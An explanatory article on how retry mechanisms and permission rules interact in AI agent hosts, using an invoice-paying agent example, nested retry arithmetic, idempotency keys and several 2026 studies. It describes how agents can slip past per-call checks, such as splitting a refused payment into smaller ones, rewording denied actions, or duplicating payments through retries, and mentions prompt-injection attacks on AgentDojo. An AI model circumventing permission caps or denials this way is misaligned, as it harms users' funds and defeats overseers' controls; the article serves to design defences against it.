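# How retries and tool permissions interact in AI agent workflows

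## How agents call tools, get permission and retry

An AI agent is a large language model that can call tools, which are functions that fetch information, such as reading an email, or change something in the world, such as paying a bill. The model itself only produces text, so another program, called the host (or sometimes the harness), sends it the task, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Tools can do damage, so hosts check calls against permission rules and sometimes ask a person for approval. Tools also fail, so agents retry. The two mechanisms interact when a retry goes through permission rules written for a single attempt. A payment can then go out twice, or one approval can cover several actions, even though each call obeyed the rules.

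### One turn of the loop

The host starts each turn by sending the model the user's task and the history of tool calls and results. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which names one tool and supplies its arguments. The host checks the call against its permission rules and, if they allow it, runs the tool. Then it appends the result to the conversation as text and calls the model again.

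*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) treats the model as untrusted throughout and its reply as "a request, not a decision". The paper's catalogue of design decisions is based mostly on Crewroom, a desktop host that Joshi built, but there is little disagreement about treating the model's reply as a request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works the same way, according to its documentation. The host enforces the permission rules, and instructions in a prompt change what the model attempts but not what the host allows.

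What the model receives after a tool call matters just as much for retries. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to move a customer list into a folder that an outside vendor collects every night. If the move works, the model receives a text that begins "Successfully moved". After a storage error the text begins "Error: move_file failed", and after a refusal it begins "Denied by organization policy". All three arrive as the same kind of message and differ only in wording. Lian and colleagues read the source code of three hosts (the OpenAI Agents SDK, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI) and found no separate marker for a refusal in any of them.

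Some frameworks have a better way to report failed tool calls than plain text. Pydantic's *Retries* explains that Pydantic AI, a Python library for building agents, returns failed calls through the model provider's own error channel where one exists. This kind of flag shows that a call failed, but does not by itself show whether the tool broke or the action was forbidden.

### Kinds of permission rule

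The basic check has three possible outcomes. *Agentao* (2026), a design for a host that developers can embed in other software, writes it as a function:

D: T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

The host uses the tool (T), its arguments (A), the state of the run (Σ) and the policy in force (P) to decide whether to run the call, ask a person for approval or refuse.

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches a call. A rule that denies every command for Amazon's cloud service therefore also blocks the one harmless listing command that a narrower rule allows. Anthropic's kit for building agents on the same software has six stages: custom code (hooks), deny rules, ask rules, the session's permission mode, allow rules, and finally a callback in which the application or a person decides. A deny rule applies even in the mode that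 skips most prompts. A call that an earlier stage approves never reaches the callback, so any safety check that a developer placed there does not run. Joshi also wants refusals to come first, but concedes that Crewroom does not yet do this.

A permission rule can cover a whole tool or only some arguments. In Claude Code, denying a tool by its bare name hides the tool from the model, while a deny rule with a pattern leaves the tool available but blocks matching calls. Argument rules match literally, so a rule on an optional argument does not match if the model omits that argument, even when the rule has a wildcard for the value.

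In *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), each permission pairs a resource with an action, such as writing to the calendar for October 15, 2026. When the agent makes a call, the framework works out which resources the call needs, subtracts those covered by each granted permission, and allows the call only if nothing remains. It does this separately for each action, so permission to read a resource does not include permission to write to it. Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that access control can keep an agent within its permissions but cannot make it do the right thing. For example, if a user asks an agent to find room for a meeting, an agent with permission to edit the calendar could delete other events.

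Some conditions depend on what the agent has already done. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, use the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". Nobody can write the recipient into a rule beforehand, because the agent only learns the name by reading the transactions. Their system, built at Google, generates a policy for each task, and for this one the policy can require the agent to list the transactions first and then send money only to a sender, and in an amount, that the list contains. A condition of this kind is a precondition. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, write preconditions in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time:

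□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

The formula requires that whenever the agent takes a destructive action a, somebody has already approved a. The host needs a record of approvals to evaluate it. Kekatos and colleagues replayed stored agent runs from AgentDojo, a security benchmark, against five rules of this form. The stored runs contained no approval events, so the approval condition could never hold and the rules reacted only to the type of action. They flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs by the model GPT-4o. This result is much stronger evidence about preconditions in hosts that don't log approvals than in hosts that do.

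A host can refuse any transfer above a set amount by reading the arguments of the pending call, but to refuse a second transfer it needs a record of the first. *Trident* (2026) provides this record by making the policy a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and permitted moves between them. The current state records how far the task has progressed, and registers store values for later checks. A call runs only if a move from the current state permits it. A policy therefore allows only one payment if it has a single payment move and no path back to the state before it. A cap on the amount alone would limit the size of each payment but not the total.

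All of these rules apply before a tool runs, whereas a sandbox applies during the run, when the operating system limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. This matters most for shell commands, because a permission rule matches the text of a command and not its result. In Anthropic's example, a rule that refuses commands beginning with "git push", which publishes code, fails to match "git -C . push", which does the same thing. According to a University of Vermont guide to Claude Code, the sandbox restricts a command and all its child processes whatever the command does, but it does not govern the agent's built-in tool for reading files. Joshi points out that a sandbox rule also describes a path and not a file, so a command might move a hidden login file into an open folder and read it there. A sandbox also offers little protection against harm on someone else's server,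 because a payment that the host has allowed leaves the machine as an ordinary network request.

### Where retries start

A retry is any further attempt at the same goal after a call fails, is refused or gets no response. A retry can start in four places, and the permission check runs again for only some of them.

Pydantic lists eight layers at which its framework can retry something, and five of them are invisible to the model. The lowest is the network client, the code that sends requests over the internet, which re-sends a request after a dropped connection, a rate limit or a server error. Pydantic is describing requests to the company that runs the model, where a duplicate mostly wastes time and money. But a tool may use the same sort of client to reach a bank. The host checks the tool call before the client first sends the request, and does not check again when the client re-sends it.

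The host's loop can also retry failed calls. LangChain, another framework, supplies a component that wraps tool calls and repeats the ones that fail. By default, it retries up to two times, waiting about a second before the first retry and doubling the wait after that. If every attempt fails, it adds the error details to the conversation as a tool result and lets the agent continue, unless the developer has set it to stop the run with an error. A permission check runs on every attempt if the developer places it inside the wrapper, but only once if it is outside.

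The model can also retry by replanning, when it receives an error and produces another tool call. Pydantic describes a tool retry as "a message to the model", and its framework sends one when arguments are invalid, when a tool times out, when the tool's code requests another try, or when the model names a tool that does not exist. The default limit is one retry per tool. The framework keeps a separate count for each tool and resets it when the tool succeeds, so a tool that alternates between failure and success never exceeds the limit, and switching to another tool starts a new count. The host treats each new attempt as a new call and checks it against the permission rules like any other. A rule about single calls does not link the attempt to the one before it.

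Finally, a person, a scheduler or a recovery program may restart the whole workflow after a crash. According to Pydantic, the new run starts with fresh retry budgets and usage limits, and it repeats everything the old run did unless it resumes from that run's message history. Records of approvals and completed payments are lost unless the host stores them somewhere that outlasts the run. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds two more occasions for retrying, when an agent delegates work to another agent and when several agents work on a task at the same time. Each can produce another request for permission to do something the user has already approved.

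Retries also come in three forms. A repeat makes the same call again, a revision calls the same tool with different arguments, and a substitution calls a different tool. Network clients and retry wrappers produce repeats. A model can produce all three, and so can a restarted workflow, since its model plans from scratch. An idempotency key lets the receiving service recognize a repeat and carry it out only once, but it can't stop a substitution from duplicating the action through another service. Frameworks sometimes steer the model towards one form. In Pydantic's library, marking a result "retried" prompts the model to correct the call, which encourages a revision. Marking it "failed" prompts the model to adapt, which leaves it free to choose another tool, and doesn't count against the retry budget.

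*Exceptions & Retries*, a manual page for Agno, another framework, gives an example of how a retry feature can go wrong. Its add_item tool adds an item to a shopping list that must hold at least three. The user types "Add milk". The tool appends milk, counts one item, and only then raises a RetryAgentRun exception with an instruction to add two more items. The model receives this as a tool error and calls add_item again.

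The call that "failed" has therefore already added milk to the list. If the model repeats the call exactly, the list will hold milk twice. If it follows the message, it will add two things that the user never mentioned. This matters little on a shopping list, and the example is only meant to demonstrate the exception. But if a payment tool moved the money first and reported a problem afterwards, each retry would make another transfer. Agno also has an exception for stopping, StopAgentRun, but it ends the loop only after the current batch of calls. If the model issued several calls in that batch, the others can still run.

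### Faults and denials

When a call doesn't succeed, the agent's next step should depend on the reason. The reason may be a fault, which is a technical failure such as a timeout or an unavailable service, or a denial, which means a permission rule forbids the call. Lian and colleagues define the proper response to each in terms of the call's effect, meaning the change it makes in the world. Different calls can have the same effect. For example, moving, copying or rewriting a file can each put it in the same folder. After a fault, if the effect is permitted, the agent should try another way to produce it if one is available. After a denial, it should stop trying to produce the effect and tell the user.

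The second half of that advice is right when the host refuses a call because of its effect, but too strict for some other refusals. Suppose a policy in Sapien requires the agent to read the inbox before sending an email. The host then refuses an early attempt to send, but allows the same call once the agent has read the inbox. Tiffany and colleagues return denials to the agent rather than the user so that the agent can correct itself. An agent that gave up at every denial would fail tasks it has permission to do. The agent needs to know whether the call was denied because of the order of the steps, the arguments or the result, and in the three hosts that Lian and colleagues examined, its only evidence is the wording of the denial message.

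Joshi therefore recommends that every refusal name its source (a person, a rule, the current mode, or the lack of anyone to ask) and state that the action did not take place. For firm rules, the message should also forbid workarounds, which Joshi thinks a bare "denied" invites. This seems sensible, but Joshi leaves open whether models retry a refused action by writing it differently, and accepts that wording can discourage such attempts but not prevent them. Preventing them would take something like an effect-level denial, which forbids achieving the same result with any tool for the rest of the session.

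### Rules about calls, harm from sequences

Most permission rules in use make little use of the Σ in *Agentao*'s formula. Kekatos and colleagues describe the typical rules as a threshold on transfer amounts, a list of permitted tools, and a prompt before any deletion. To apply them, the host inspects the pending call and at most a flag from earlier in the session. But whether a call is harmful often depends on what happened before it. A transfer may be dangerous because of where the agent found the payee, and a deletion because nobody approved it. With retries, a payment may be harmful only because an identical one went through a minute earlier.

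Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) formalize this gap in *Local Allow, Global Deny*. They contrast a local check, which judges each action by itself, with a global policy, which expresses what the user authorized for the whole task. That policy includes consent, which must cover the actions taken together as well as each one. They write that authorization "does not compose", meaning that a sequence can pass every local check and still violate the global policy.

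The strongest theorem that Pandey and colleagues prove concerns purpose and does not extend to retries. In their example, a scheduling assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. If the times it offers depend on the hidden reasons, the leak is visible only when two runs are compared. They prove that a monitor which watches one run at a time, and never raises a false alarm, detects none of these violations. A double payment is easier to detect because both payments appear in one record. So do a refused transfer and a later call that achieves it anyway, and Lian and colleagues make the same point about denied effects. A host that keeps a record of the run can in principle catch these problems, provided that a restart does not erase the record between the two calls. Catching them is thus mostly an engineering problem, because the host has to keep the relevant history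 and somebody has to write rules that use it.

### An invented example: the invoice agent

In a hypothetical example, a company lets an agent pay its suppliers' invoices. The agent has four tools: one to read an invoice, one to check the supplier's name and bank account against the company's records, one to pay, and one to send email. Three rules govern the payment tool.

| Rule | Kind | What the host must know to apply it |
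|---|---|---|
| The agent must check the supplier before paying | Precondition | Which calls the agent has already made, and for which supplier |
| Each payment call may move at most $1,000 | Limit on amount | The arguments of the pending call |
| The user must approve each payment | Ask rule | The user's answer, and which payment it concerned |

The agent receives an invoice for $800, checks the supplier and proposes the payment. The host prompts the user, who approves one payment of $800, and the payment tool sends the request to the bank.

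The rules do not limit the number of payments or their total. They also do not cover email, although an email to the accounts department could get a supplier paid. If the bank does not respond, a second call for $800 is still under the cap, and the supplier check is still on record. The approval rule may or may not stop that call, depending on whether the host stored the user's approval as permission for that one payment or as permission to use the payment tool.

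## How retries multiply calls that are each allowed

Retry limits multiply when one layer of software retries inside another. Suppose a network client tries each request up to three times, and the host's loop goes through up to six rounds of this before giving up. If every attempt fails, the service at the other end receives 3 × 6 = 18 requests. If someone then restarts the workflow from the beginning, it receives 36. With n₁ tries at the lowest layer, n₂ at the next and so on up to layer k, the maximum is

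N = n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ

Joshi found this three-by-six pattern in Crewroom. A relay between Crewroom and the model provider answered every request with an overload error, and Crewroom sent 18 requests over about 260 seconds before it gave up. The user couldn't have learned this from the screen, because the retry counter restarted each round and never got past "2 of 10". The log recorded "after 3 attempts". This was a test of one host by the person who built it. The requests went to the model provider, not to a tool, but retries multiply tool calls in the same way.

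Engineers of ordinary web services have known about this problem for years. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from its book on running reliable services, gives the example of three layers that each retry three times. Each layer makes four attempts, so one click can cause 4³ = 64 attempts on an overloaded database. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes five layers with "three retries at each layer" and gives the result as 243 times the load. That figure is 3⁵, which counts three tries per layer in total. Three retries after a first try would give 4⁵ = 1,024, so it matters whether a setting counts tries or retries.

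Nested retries are also hard to notice in normal operation. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of failing, a request is sent about 1.05 times on average, whether the limit is 3 or 36. The number of sends reaches the full product of the nested limits only when the failure persists, as in an outage.

Some agents have more retry layers than Crewroom. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of web research agents, uses a framework that retries model requests, makes up to three attempts to recover a malformed response, runs a failed batch process up to twice, and resumes from a saved checkpoint up to three times. The paper notes that these layers may overlap. However, the framework does not automatically retry failed calls to web tools, and returns the error to the model.

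### A limit on each call does not limit the total

The invoice agent's $1,000 cap on each payment allows two $800 payments, which total $1,600. If a rule limits each payment to c and the software sends N payments, the rule limits the total only to N × c. Whoever wrote the permission rule chose c, but N depends on the retry settings, which someone else may have chosen to survive outages.

The table below shows the worst case for an $800 invoice. It assumes that every send moves the money but the host records only failures, which can happen if the bank pays and its replies get lost. It also assumes that the host checks permission once per round of its loop, above the network client.

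| Retry settings | Permission checks | Payments sent | Total moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 1 | 1 | $800 |
| Client tries three times | 1 | 3 | $2,400 |
| Same client, six rounds of the loop | 6 | 18 | $14,400 |
| The same, with one restart | 12 | 36 | $28,800 |

Every check in the table passes the $1,000 rule, so the rule wouldn't stop 18 identical payments, though a real bank might well do so. The approval rule would help only if the host asked the user again before each payment.

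Revisions can also get around the cap. If the host refuses a $1,200 payment, the model can split it into two $600 payments, and both pass. Even a model that isn't malicious may do this, because splitting an oversized request is a sensible response to many technical limits, and the model may wrongly treat the cap as one of them.

### Why authorization does not compose

Pandey and colleagues formalize the general argument. They assume a single agent that works on one task and makes a finite sequence of tool calls, each of which can change the state of its environment. The local check on each call can read both the call and the current state. They define a compositional authorization failure as a case where every call passes its check but the sequence violates the global policy. The argument holds even if no attacker has taken over the model or broken a check.

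The two payments are a small example. Let p₁ and p₂ be payments of $800 for the same invoice:

Local check: amount(p₁) ≤ 1,000 and amount(p₂) ≤ 1,000

Global policy: amount(p₁) + amount(p₂) ≤ 800

Both local checks pass, but the sum is 1,600. One such counterexample is enough to prove that local authorization does not imply global authorization.

If the "current state" that the local check reads includes a running total, a check on one call can enforce the global limit, and the counterexample no longer holds. Pandey and colleagues' results support this reading. They prove that cumulative consent is a safety property, which means that every violation happens at an identifiable call (here, the second payment), and that a monitor with the right record can stop it. For retries, the argument is therefore an objection to local checks without memory, not to local checks in general.

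Of the six agent guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed, four keep no cumulative record of consent, based on their published designs rather than on running their code. They also tested a live agent, Qwen3-30B, on a calendar task where the user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action to the declared purpose brought no clear improvement, with the agent exceeding the limit in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that added up the disclosures reduced this to 0 of 60, and it blocked none of the 60 runs of a harmless control task.

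A second model, Gemma-4, did not exceed the limit in any condition, so the failure rate depends heavily on the model. The test also wasn't about retries, but a guard that adds up disclosures would count a repeated disclosure like any other.

### Checks that can err

The rules so far give the same answer every time, even if they ask too narrow a question. Some hosts instead use a second language model as a judge of whether a call is acceptable, and such a judge can make mistakes. Each retry gives it another chance to make one. If every attempt independently has probability q of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

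1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 5% and ten attempts, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 18 attempts it is about 60%.

The independence assumption is doubtful, though. If a call's wording fools the judge once, it will probably do so again. At the extreme, 5% of calls might fool the judge every time and the other 95% never. The chance that at least one of ten attempts fools the judge would then stay at 5%. If 2.5% of calls always fool the judge and its other errors are independent, with the average still 5%, the chance is about 25%. Now suppose q, the chance that a call fools the judge, differs between calls but stays fixed when the agent repeats a call. If q averages 5%, the chance over ten attempts can't exceed about 40%, because (1 − q)ⁿ is a convex function of q.

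Pandey and colleagues' experiment with judges shows how strongly errors can correlate. Nine models judged the individual steps of a scheduling agent that leaked private information through its choice of meeting times, in ten scenarios repeated three times each. Eight judges passed every step in all 30 cases, and the ninth blocked something in only three. All nine blocked an obvious violation 30 times out of 30. The judges saw only one run at a time, so they lacked the information needed to detect the leak, and asking them again could not provide it.

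Revising a refused call can instead raise the risk. An agent that learns why the judge refused the call may write a more persuasive version. The chance of a wrong pass could then rise with each attempt, and 40% would no longer be an upper limit.

A deterministic rule avoids the problem for exact repeats. Under *Agentao*'s formula, a refused call stays refused however often the agent repeats it, unless the state or the policy changes. But a deterministic rule that allowed the first $800 payment will also allow an identical second one, unless the first payment changed something the rule checks.

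### What retries gain

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) provides an early measurement of the benefits of retries. Its method, LLMCert-T, estimates how often an agent chooses a suitable tool when other people can add misleading tools to the pool. In the retry experiments, a search step selected ten tools from about 300, and the small model Llama-3.1 8B chose from those ten. One condition added useless tools with labels such as "[official]". Another added near-duplicates that could crowd the right tool out of the ten. After a wrong choice, the model received simulated feedback, such as a permission error or an irrelevant output, and could try again.

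| Retries allowed | Misleading labels | Near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| One, without memory of the first try | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| One, with the tried tool removed | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Two, with the tool's feedback shown | 0.70 | 0.73 |

These figures are upper bounds, at 95% confidence, on the probability of a suitable choice. With 1,000 trials, each bound should be only two or three percentage points above the observed success rate, so retries do seem to help. It is less clear which feature helps most, because the last row adds both a second retry and the feedback.

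The table also suggests that the model's errors are correlated. If a second try were independent of the first, one retry would raise a success rate of 0.50 to 0.75. The bound rose only to 0.57, so the model probably made the same mistake again in most cases. Removing the tool it had already tried helped somewhat. The exact levels are less reliable, since they come from one small, old model and another model judged the results. In an audit of 200 outcomes from the main experiments, that judge wrongly passed eight.

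Yeon and colleagues restrict retries to tasks where a mistake is recoverable. Even there, a run succeeds only if the agent finds a suitable tool before making an unsafe call. For destructive tasks, the first wrong call decides the outcome, because no later call can undo a leaked password or an irreversible deletion. These results support letting an agent retry a search tool, but not giving it more retries with a payment tool.

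*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) gives another reason why attempts are not independent. The failed attempt stays in the model's context, the text it receives on each turn, and can affect the next attempt. In the paper's mathematical model, clearing the context before a retry reduces the number of attempts needed. Clearing it is dangerous for an agent that makes payments, because this also removes the record of what the agent has already paid. The host would need to keep that record itself.

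### Limiting the number of attempts

The most direct remedy for multiplying retries is a single budget that all layers share. Google suggests, for example, allowing 60 retries per minute in a process and then letting further requests fail. For agents, AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* recommends a cap on retries within each run and a counter shared across all runs. The shared counter is useful when a workflow restarts, because the new run resets the cap but not the counter. Amazon's policy engine can read this counter when deciding whether to permit a retry, so it can refuse one when the shared budget is exhausted.

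A budget can also cover different forms of retry. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes separate counters for retries, replanning, tool substitution and switches to another model, along with limits on time and cost. Failed recovery attempts also count against the budget. This is better than counting only identical calls, because an agent could avoid that limit by changing tools.

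A retry budget that protects a server from overload may still be far too high for payments, since sixty retries per minute could mean sixty duplicate payments per minute. The host also has to recognize retries, which is difficult when the model replans and issues what looks like a new call. And blocking a retry does not stop the original attempt. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies overloaded language model servers, describes a retry budget that blocks the second request while the first keeps running with no client waiting for it. A payment could keep running in the same way.

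Another remedy is to let only one layer decide on retries. The Amazon Builders' Library generally recommends this for operations that use few resources, but acknowledges that retrying at the top of a stack can waste work the lower layers have already done. Joshi describes a version for agent hosts, in which one function takes the error type, retry counters, elapsed time and other facts, and returns a single action. A developer can test this function against a table of inputs and expected actions, one row at a time. Crewroom has such a function but still sent 18 requests, because the layer below it retried on its own.

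This mistake is easy to make, since many libraries retry by default. The standard client software from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes up to three attempts per request, so a developer who puts it inside a six-round loop again gets 18 attempts if each one fails with a retryable error. The client never retries authorization errors, and its retry quota may lower the total by stopping retries when they keep failing. For tools that change something in the world, it seems safer to switch off automatic retries, as *LongSearchEval*'s framework does for its web tools. Each retry then becomes a new tool call, which the host checks. But this only reduces the number of attempts. Even one retry can cause a double payment, and the layer in charge of retries can't stop a person from restarting the workflow.

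### Limiting the total

A cumulative limit addresses the money directly. The host keeps a running total S of the payments it has sent and allows a new payment of amount a only if

S + a ≤ C

where C is the limit for the task, the day or some other period. With C = $1,000, the first $800 payment passes and the second does not.

The host should add each payment to S when sending it, not when the bank confirms it, because an unconfirmed payment may have gone through. It should check and update S in one indivisible step, or two agents working at the same time could both read S = 0 and both pay. It must also store S where it will survive a restart. The check must run below every layer that can resend a request, since otherwise S could include only one payment when the bank receives three.

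Even a correct cumulative limit only caps the loss and does not prevent duplicate payments. Under the same $1,000 limit, an agent could pay a $200 invoice five times, and the limit would then block a legitimate $800 invoice. The limit also covers only the tools that somebody has connected to the total, so a payment requested by email would not count.

### Permission tokens

Some systems replace standing permissions with short-lived tokens. In *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), each tool call needs a signed token that specifies the agent, action, resource, declared purpose and session, along with an expiry time and a call budget. In the sample policy for a bank, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The agent must already hold a token for reading the balance, and the recipient can't come solely from untrusted text, such as a retrieved document. A gateway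 verifies the token before forwarding the call to the tool.

AgentCap can also forbid combinations of permissions. For example, a policy can prevent an agent from having both access to customer data and permission to send external messages in the same session. In one test policy, the prerequisites for deleting a customer conflicted with a forbidden combination, so no agent could ever get permission to delete one. AgentCap's analysis tool found the conflict before deployment. Otherwise, an agent would have been refused on every retry.

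The purpose and source checks can block calls that a call budget would allow. In a controlled scenario, a baseline with only expiry times and call budgets allowed eight calls before its budget ran out, while AgentCap completed the legitimate workflow and blocked all three malicious calls. On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 33.23% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 7.2 percentage points. These experiments tested whether hidden instructions could hijack an agent, so they provide little evidence about accidental retries.

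AgentCap checks seven conditions before it issues a token, but none of them limits the number of tokens or the total amount. If the invoice agent proposes a second $800 payment, it can get a second single-use token if it still meets the other conditions. Forbidding certain combinations of different permissions doesn't stop an agent from using the same permission twice. And if the payment tool's own network client resends a request, the gateway still counts only one call, because the resend happens beyond it.

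AgentCap does respond to repeated refusals. Each agent has a trust score t between 0 and 1, which changes as follows:

After a denial or other anomaly: t′ = t × (1 − 0.3)

After a normal outcome: t′ = t + 0.01 × (1 − t)

The default starting score is 0.8. Three anomalies in a row reduce it to 0.274, and AgentCap then cuts the agent off from all its permissions. This limits an agent that keeps probing for a gap, but the default values look harsh for honest mistakes. If an agent tries to pay before it has read the balance, the denial reduces its score to 0.56, while the sample bank policy requires 0.8 for a payment. By these formulas, the agent would need 79 normal outcomes before it could pay. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't report such a case, and a developer can choose gentler values. Still, a host that uses trust scores should probably not treat a step taken in the wrong order like an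 attack.

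## Retrying a call whose outcome is unknown

Limits on retries and totals cap the cost of duplicate payments, but they don't determine whether the invoice agent should resend the $800 when the bank hasn't answered. A timeout means only that the client stopped waiting. The request may never have reached the bank, or the bank may have paid and its reply been lost. The agent receives the same error in both cases. *Advanced error handling*, from the payment company Stripe's developer manual, warns that restoring the connection doesn't reveal whether the original request succeeded.

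Some explicit errors also leave the outcome unknown. Stripe tells developers to treat a 500 response (internal server error) as indeterminate, because the operation may have had effects before the error occurred. A rate-limit error is safer to retry because Stripe sends it before starting to execute the request.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting the two. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security guide from the US National Security Agency, notes that MCP does not enforce idempotency, the property that repeating an operation has no further effect. Under the July revision, described in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a broken response stream loses the request in flight, and the client must re-issue it as a new request with a new ID. If a payment tool takes no idempotency key, the client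 is then repeating a payment without knowing whether the first one went through. Cancelling the first request doesn't make the retry safe because, according to Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, a server must treat a closed stream as a cancellation but only "should" stop work as soon as practical, and the payment may have gone through by then.

### What "not found" can mean

The obvious next step is to look for the payment in the list of recent payments. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a test of how models decide about retries, distinguishes three situations in which this lookup returns "not found". The original call may have failed for good, it may still be running and take effect later, or it may have finished without showing up yet, since many services update their lists and search indexes with a delay.

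The table shows how much the supplier eventually receives in each situation, if the bank honors idempotency keys and the first request carried one.

| Agent's next step | Failed for good | Still running | Finished, not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat without a key | $800 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Repeat with a new key | $800 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Repeat with the original key | $800 | $800 | $800 |
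| Do not repeat | $0 | $800 | $800 |

A repeat without a key duplicates the payment in two of the three situations. Liu and colleagues weight the situations equally only for scoring, so this fraction is not the probability of a duplicate. If most timeouts at a particular bank come from requests that never arrived, a blind repeat will usually work there. Doing nothing leaves the invoice unpaid if the first call failed.

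### When a retry is justified

Liu and colleagues allow a retry on either of two grounds. A valid idempotency key may protect the repeat, or every situation consistent with the evidence may rule out both an existing effect and a later one. In symbols:

AdmitRetry(a; o, c) = ProtectedReplay(a, c) ∨ ∀w ∈ W(o, c) [Terminal(w) ∧ EffectFree(w)]

Here a is the proposed retry, including its key if it has one, o is what the agent has observed, and c is the contract, which contains the service's guarantees about keys and lookups. W(o, c) is the set of situations that fit both o and c. Terminal means that the original attempt has ended and can't take effect later, and EffectFree means that it has had no effect so far. The set must not be empty, because any statement about every situation in an empty set is trivially true. If the observation contradicts the contract, the set is empty, and Liu and colleagues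 require the caller to reject the inconsistency rather than treat it as permission.

The agent may repeat the call for the $800 payment if the first request carried an idempotency key, the bank still honors that key, and the repeat uses the same key and arguments. Without a key, the agent needs the bank to confirm that the first payment failed and that the failure is final. The payment's absence from a list isn't enough. If the agent has neither a valid key nor that confirmation, it should leave the payment unresolved and tell a person. A new permission token wouldn't help, because it authorizes another payment without showing what happened to the first.

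Under the rule, a retry is justified by the evidence the agent has when it retries, not by the result. If an agent repeats a payment without checking what happened to the first attempt, and its situation happens to be the one in the first column of the table, it has paid correctly only by luck.

The retry rule can also conflict with a permission rule. Under the cumulative limit of $1,000, the host will refuse a second request for $800, even if the request reuses the original key and so can't move any more money. The host could avoid this by counting requests with the same key only once toward the limit, for as long as the bank honors that key.

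### What a key guarantees

According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the company's main API (v1) saves the first response under the request's idempotency key once execution has begun. When another request arrives with the same key, Stripe compares its parameters with the original's. If they match, Stripe returns the saved response without repeating the operation. If the first request is still running, the client may get a conflict error and should wait before retrying with the same key.

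An idempotency key prevents a retry from repeating an effect, but the agent may still not learn whether the first call succeeded. Stripe's API v1 saves 500 errors along with other responses, so each retry may return the same error without showing whether the payment went through. The agent then has to look up the payment or wait for a notification. Stripe's newer API v2 handles this better because it tries to complete failed work on a retry and returns an updated response.

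The protection disappears if the key changes. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* describes key generation as the point where most teams go wrong. If the software builds the key from the current time or a random number when it retries, the service treats the repeat as a new operation. AWS recommends computing the key from the workflow ID, task type and request body. This seems fragile for agents, because the key would change if a model replanned and described the payment in slightly different words, or if a restarted workflow got a new ID.

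Stripe suggests a random key or one derived from an existing object, such as a shopping cart. A random key works if the application stores it before the first attempt and sends it with that attempt and every retry. The invoice agent could instead use the invoice number, which doesn't depend on the model's wording. But a second installment on the same invoice would then look like a repeat of the first, so the key has to identify one intended payment.

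If the agent reuses a key with changed arguments, such as a different amount, Stripe returns an error, which is safe. If the agent then sends the changed request with a new key, it can start a second payment. Stripe tells developers to confirm first that the original operation didn't succeed and isn't still running, which is the second half of Liu and colleagues' rule.

Keys also expire. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in API v1 and may then delete them, after which a request with an old key counts as new. After 24 hours, Stripe advises developers not to retry with either the old key or a new one, but to look up the payment and, if that fails, contact support. Stripe's API v2 has a 30-day window, while Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives only 30 minutes for that billing service. If a workflow crashes at noon and somebody restarts it at one o'clock, the original key still protects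 against a duplicate payment at Stripe but not at Chargebee.

A tool may also accept a key and ignore it. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested agents with a simulated tool that posts to four social networks and accepts a key for each, although only one network honors it. The tool's description mentions this, but a real tool's description might not. An agent also can't add protection after sending the first request without a key, because a key on the second request doesn't link it to the first.

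Even a service that honors keys can mistake a repeat for a new call. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes this flaw in a system that evaluates agents' calls against policy and records them. The system stores the record in one database transaction and completes the key's entry in another. If the database saves the record but the confirmation gets lost, the system reports an error and releases the key, so a repeat with the same key counts as new. The researchers found the flaw by reading the code. The failure that triggers it occurred once in their tests, but they observed no duplicate. In this system, the result would only be a second record of one call, but a payment service with the same flaw could pay twice. Storing the record and completing the key's entry in a single transaction fixes the flaw.

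### Whether models choose the right key

Liu and colleagues' first study tested whether three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, would reuse a valid key. In each prompt, a first call to start an automated workflow, open an issue, create a release or post a review comment had timed out, and a lookup had returned "not found". The prompt stated that this result could be out of date and the original call might still take effect. It also included the original key and stated that the service would carry out requests with that key only once.

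The model then made one decision. It could repeat the call without a key, repeat it with a key of its choice, declare the task complete, wait, or leave the matter unresolved. Only repeating the call with the original key was sure to complete the task exactly once.

What varied was one line that mentioned a second, invalid key. Each model made 40 decisions per version, from four tasks, two ways of assigning the names "key-A" and "key-B", and five repetitions. Sol and Terra used the valid key in 40 of 40 decisions in every version. Luna's results depended on the wording:

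| How the prompt described the invalid key | Used the valid key | Used the invalid key | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

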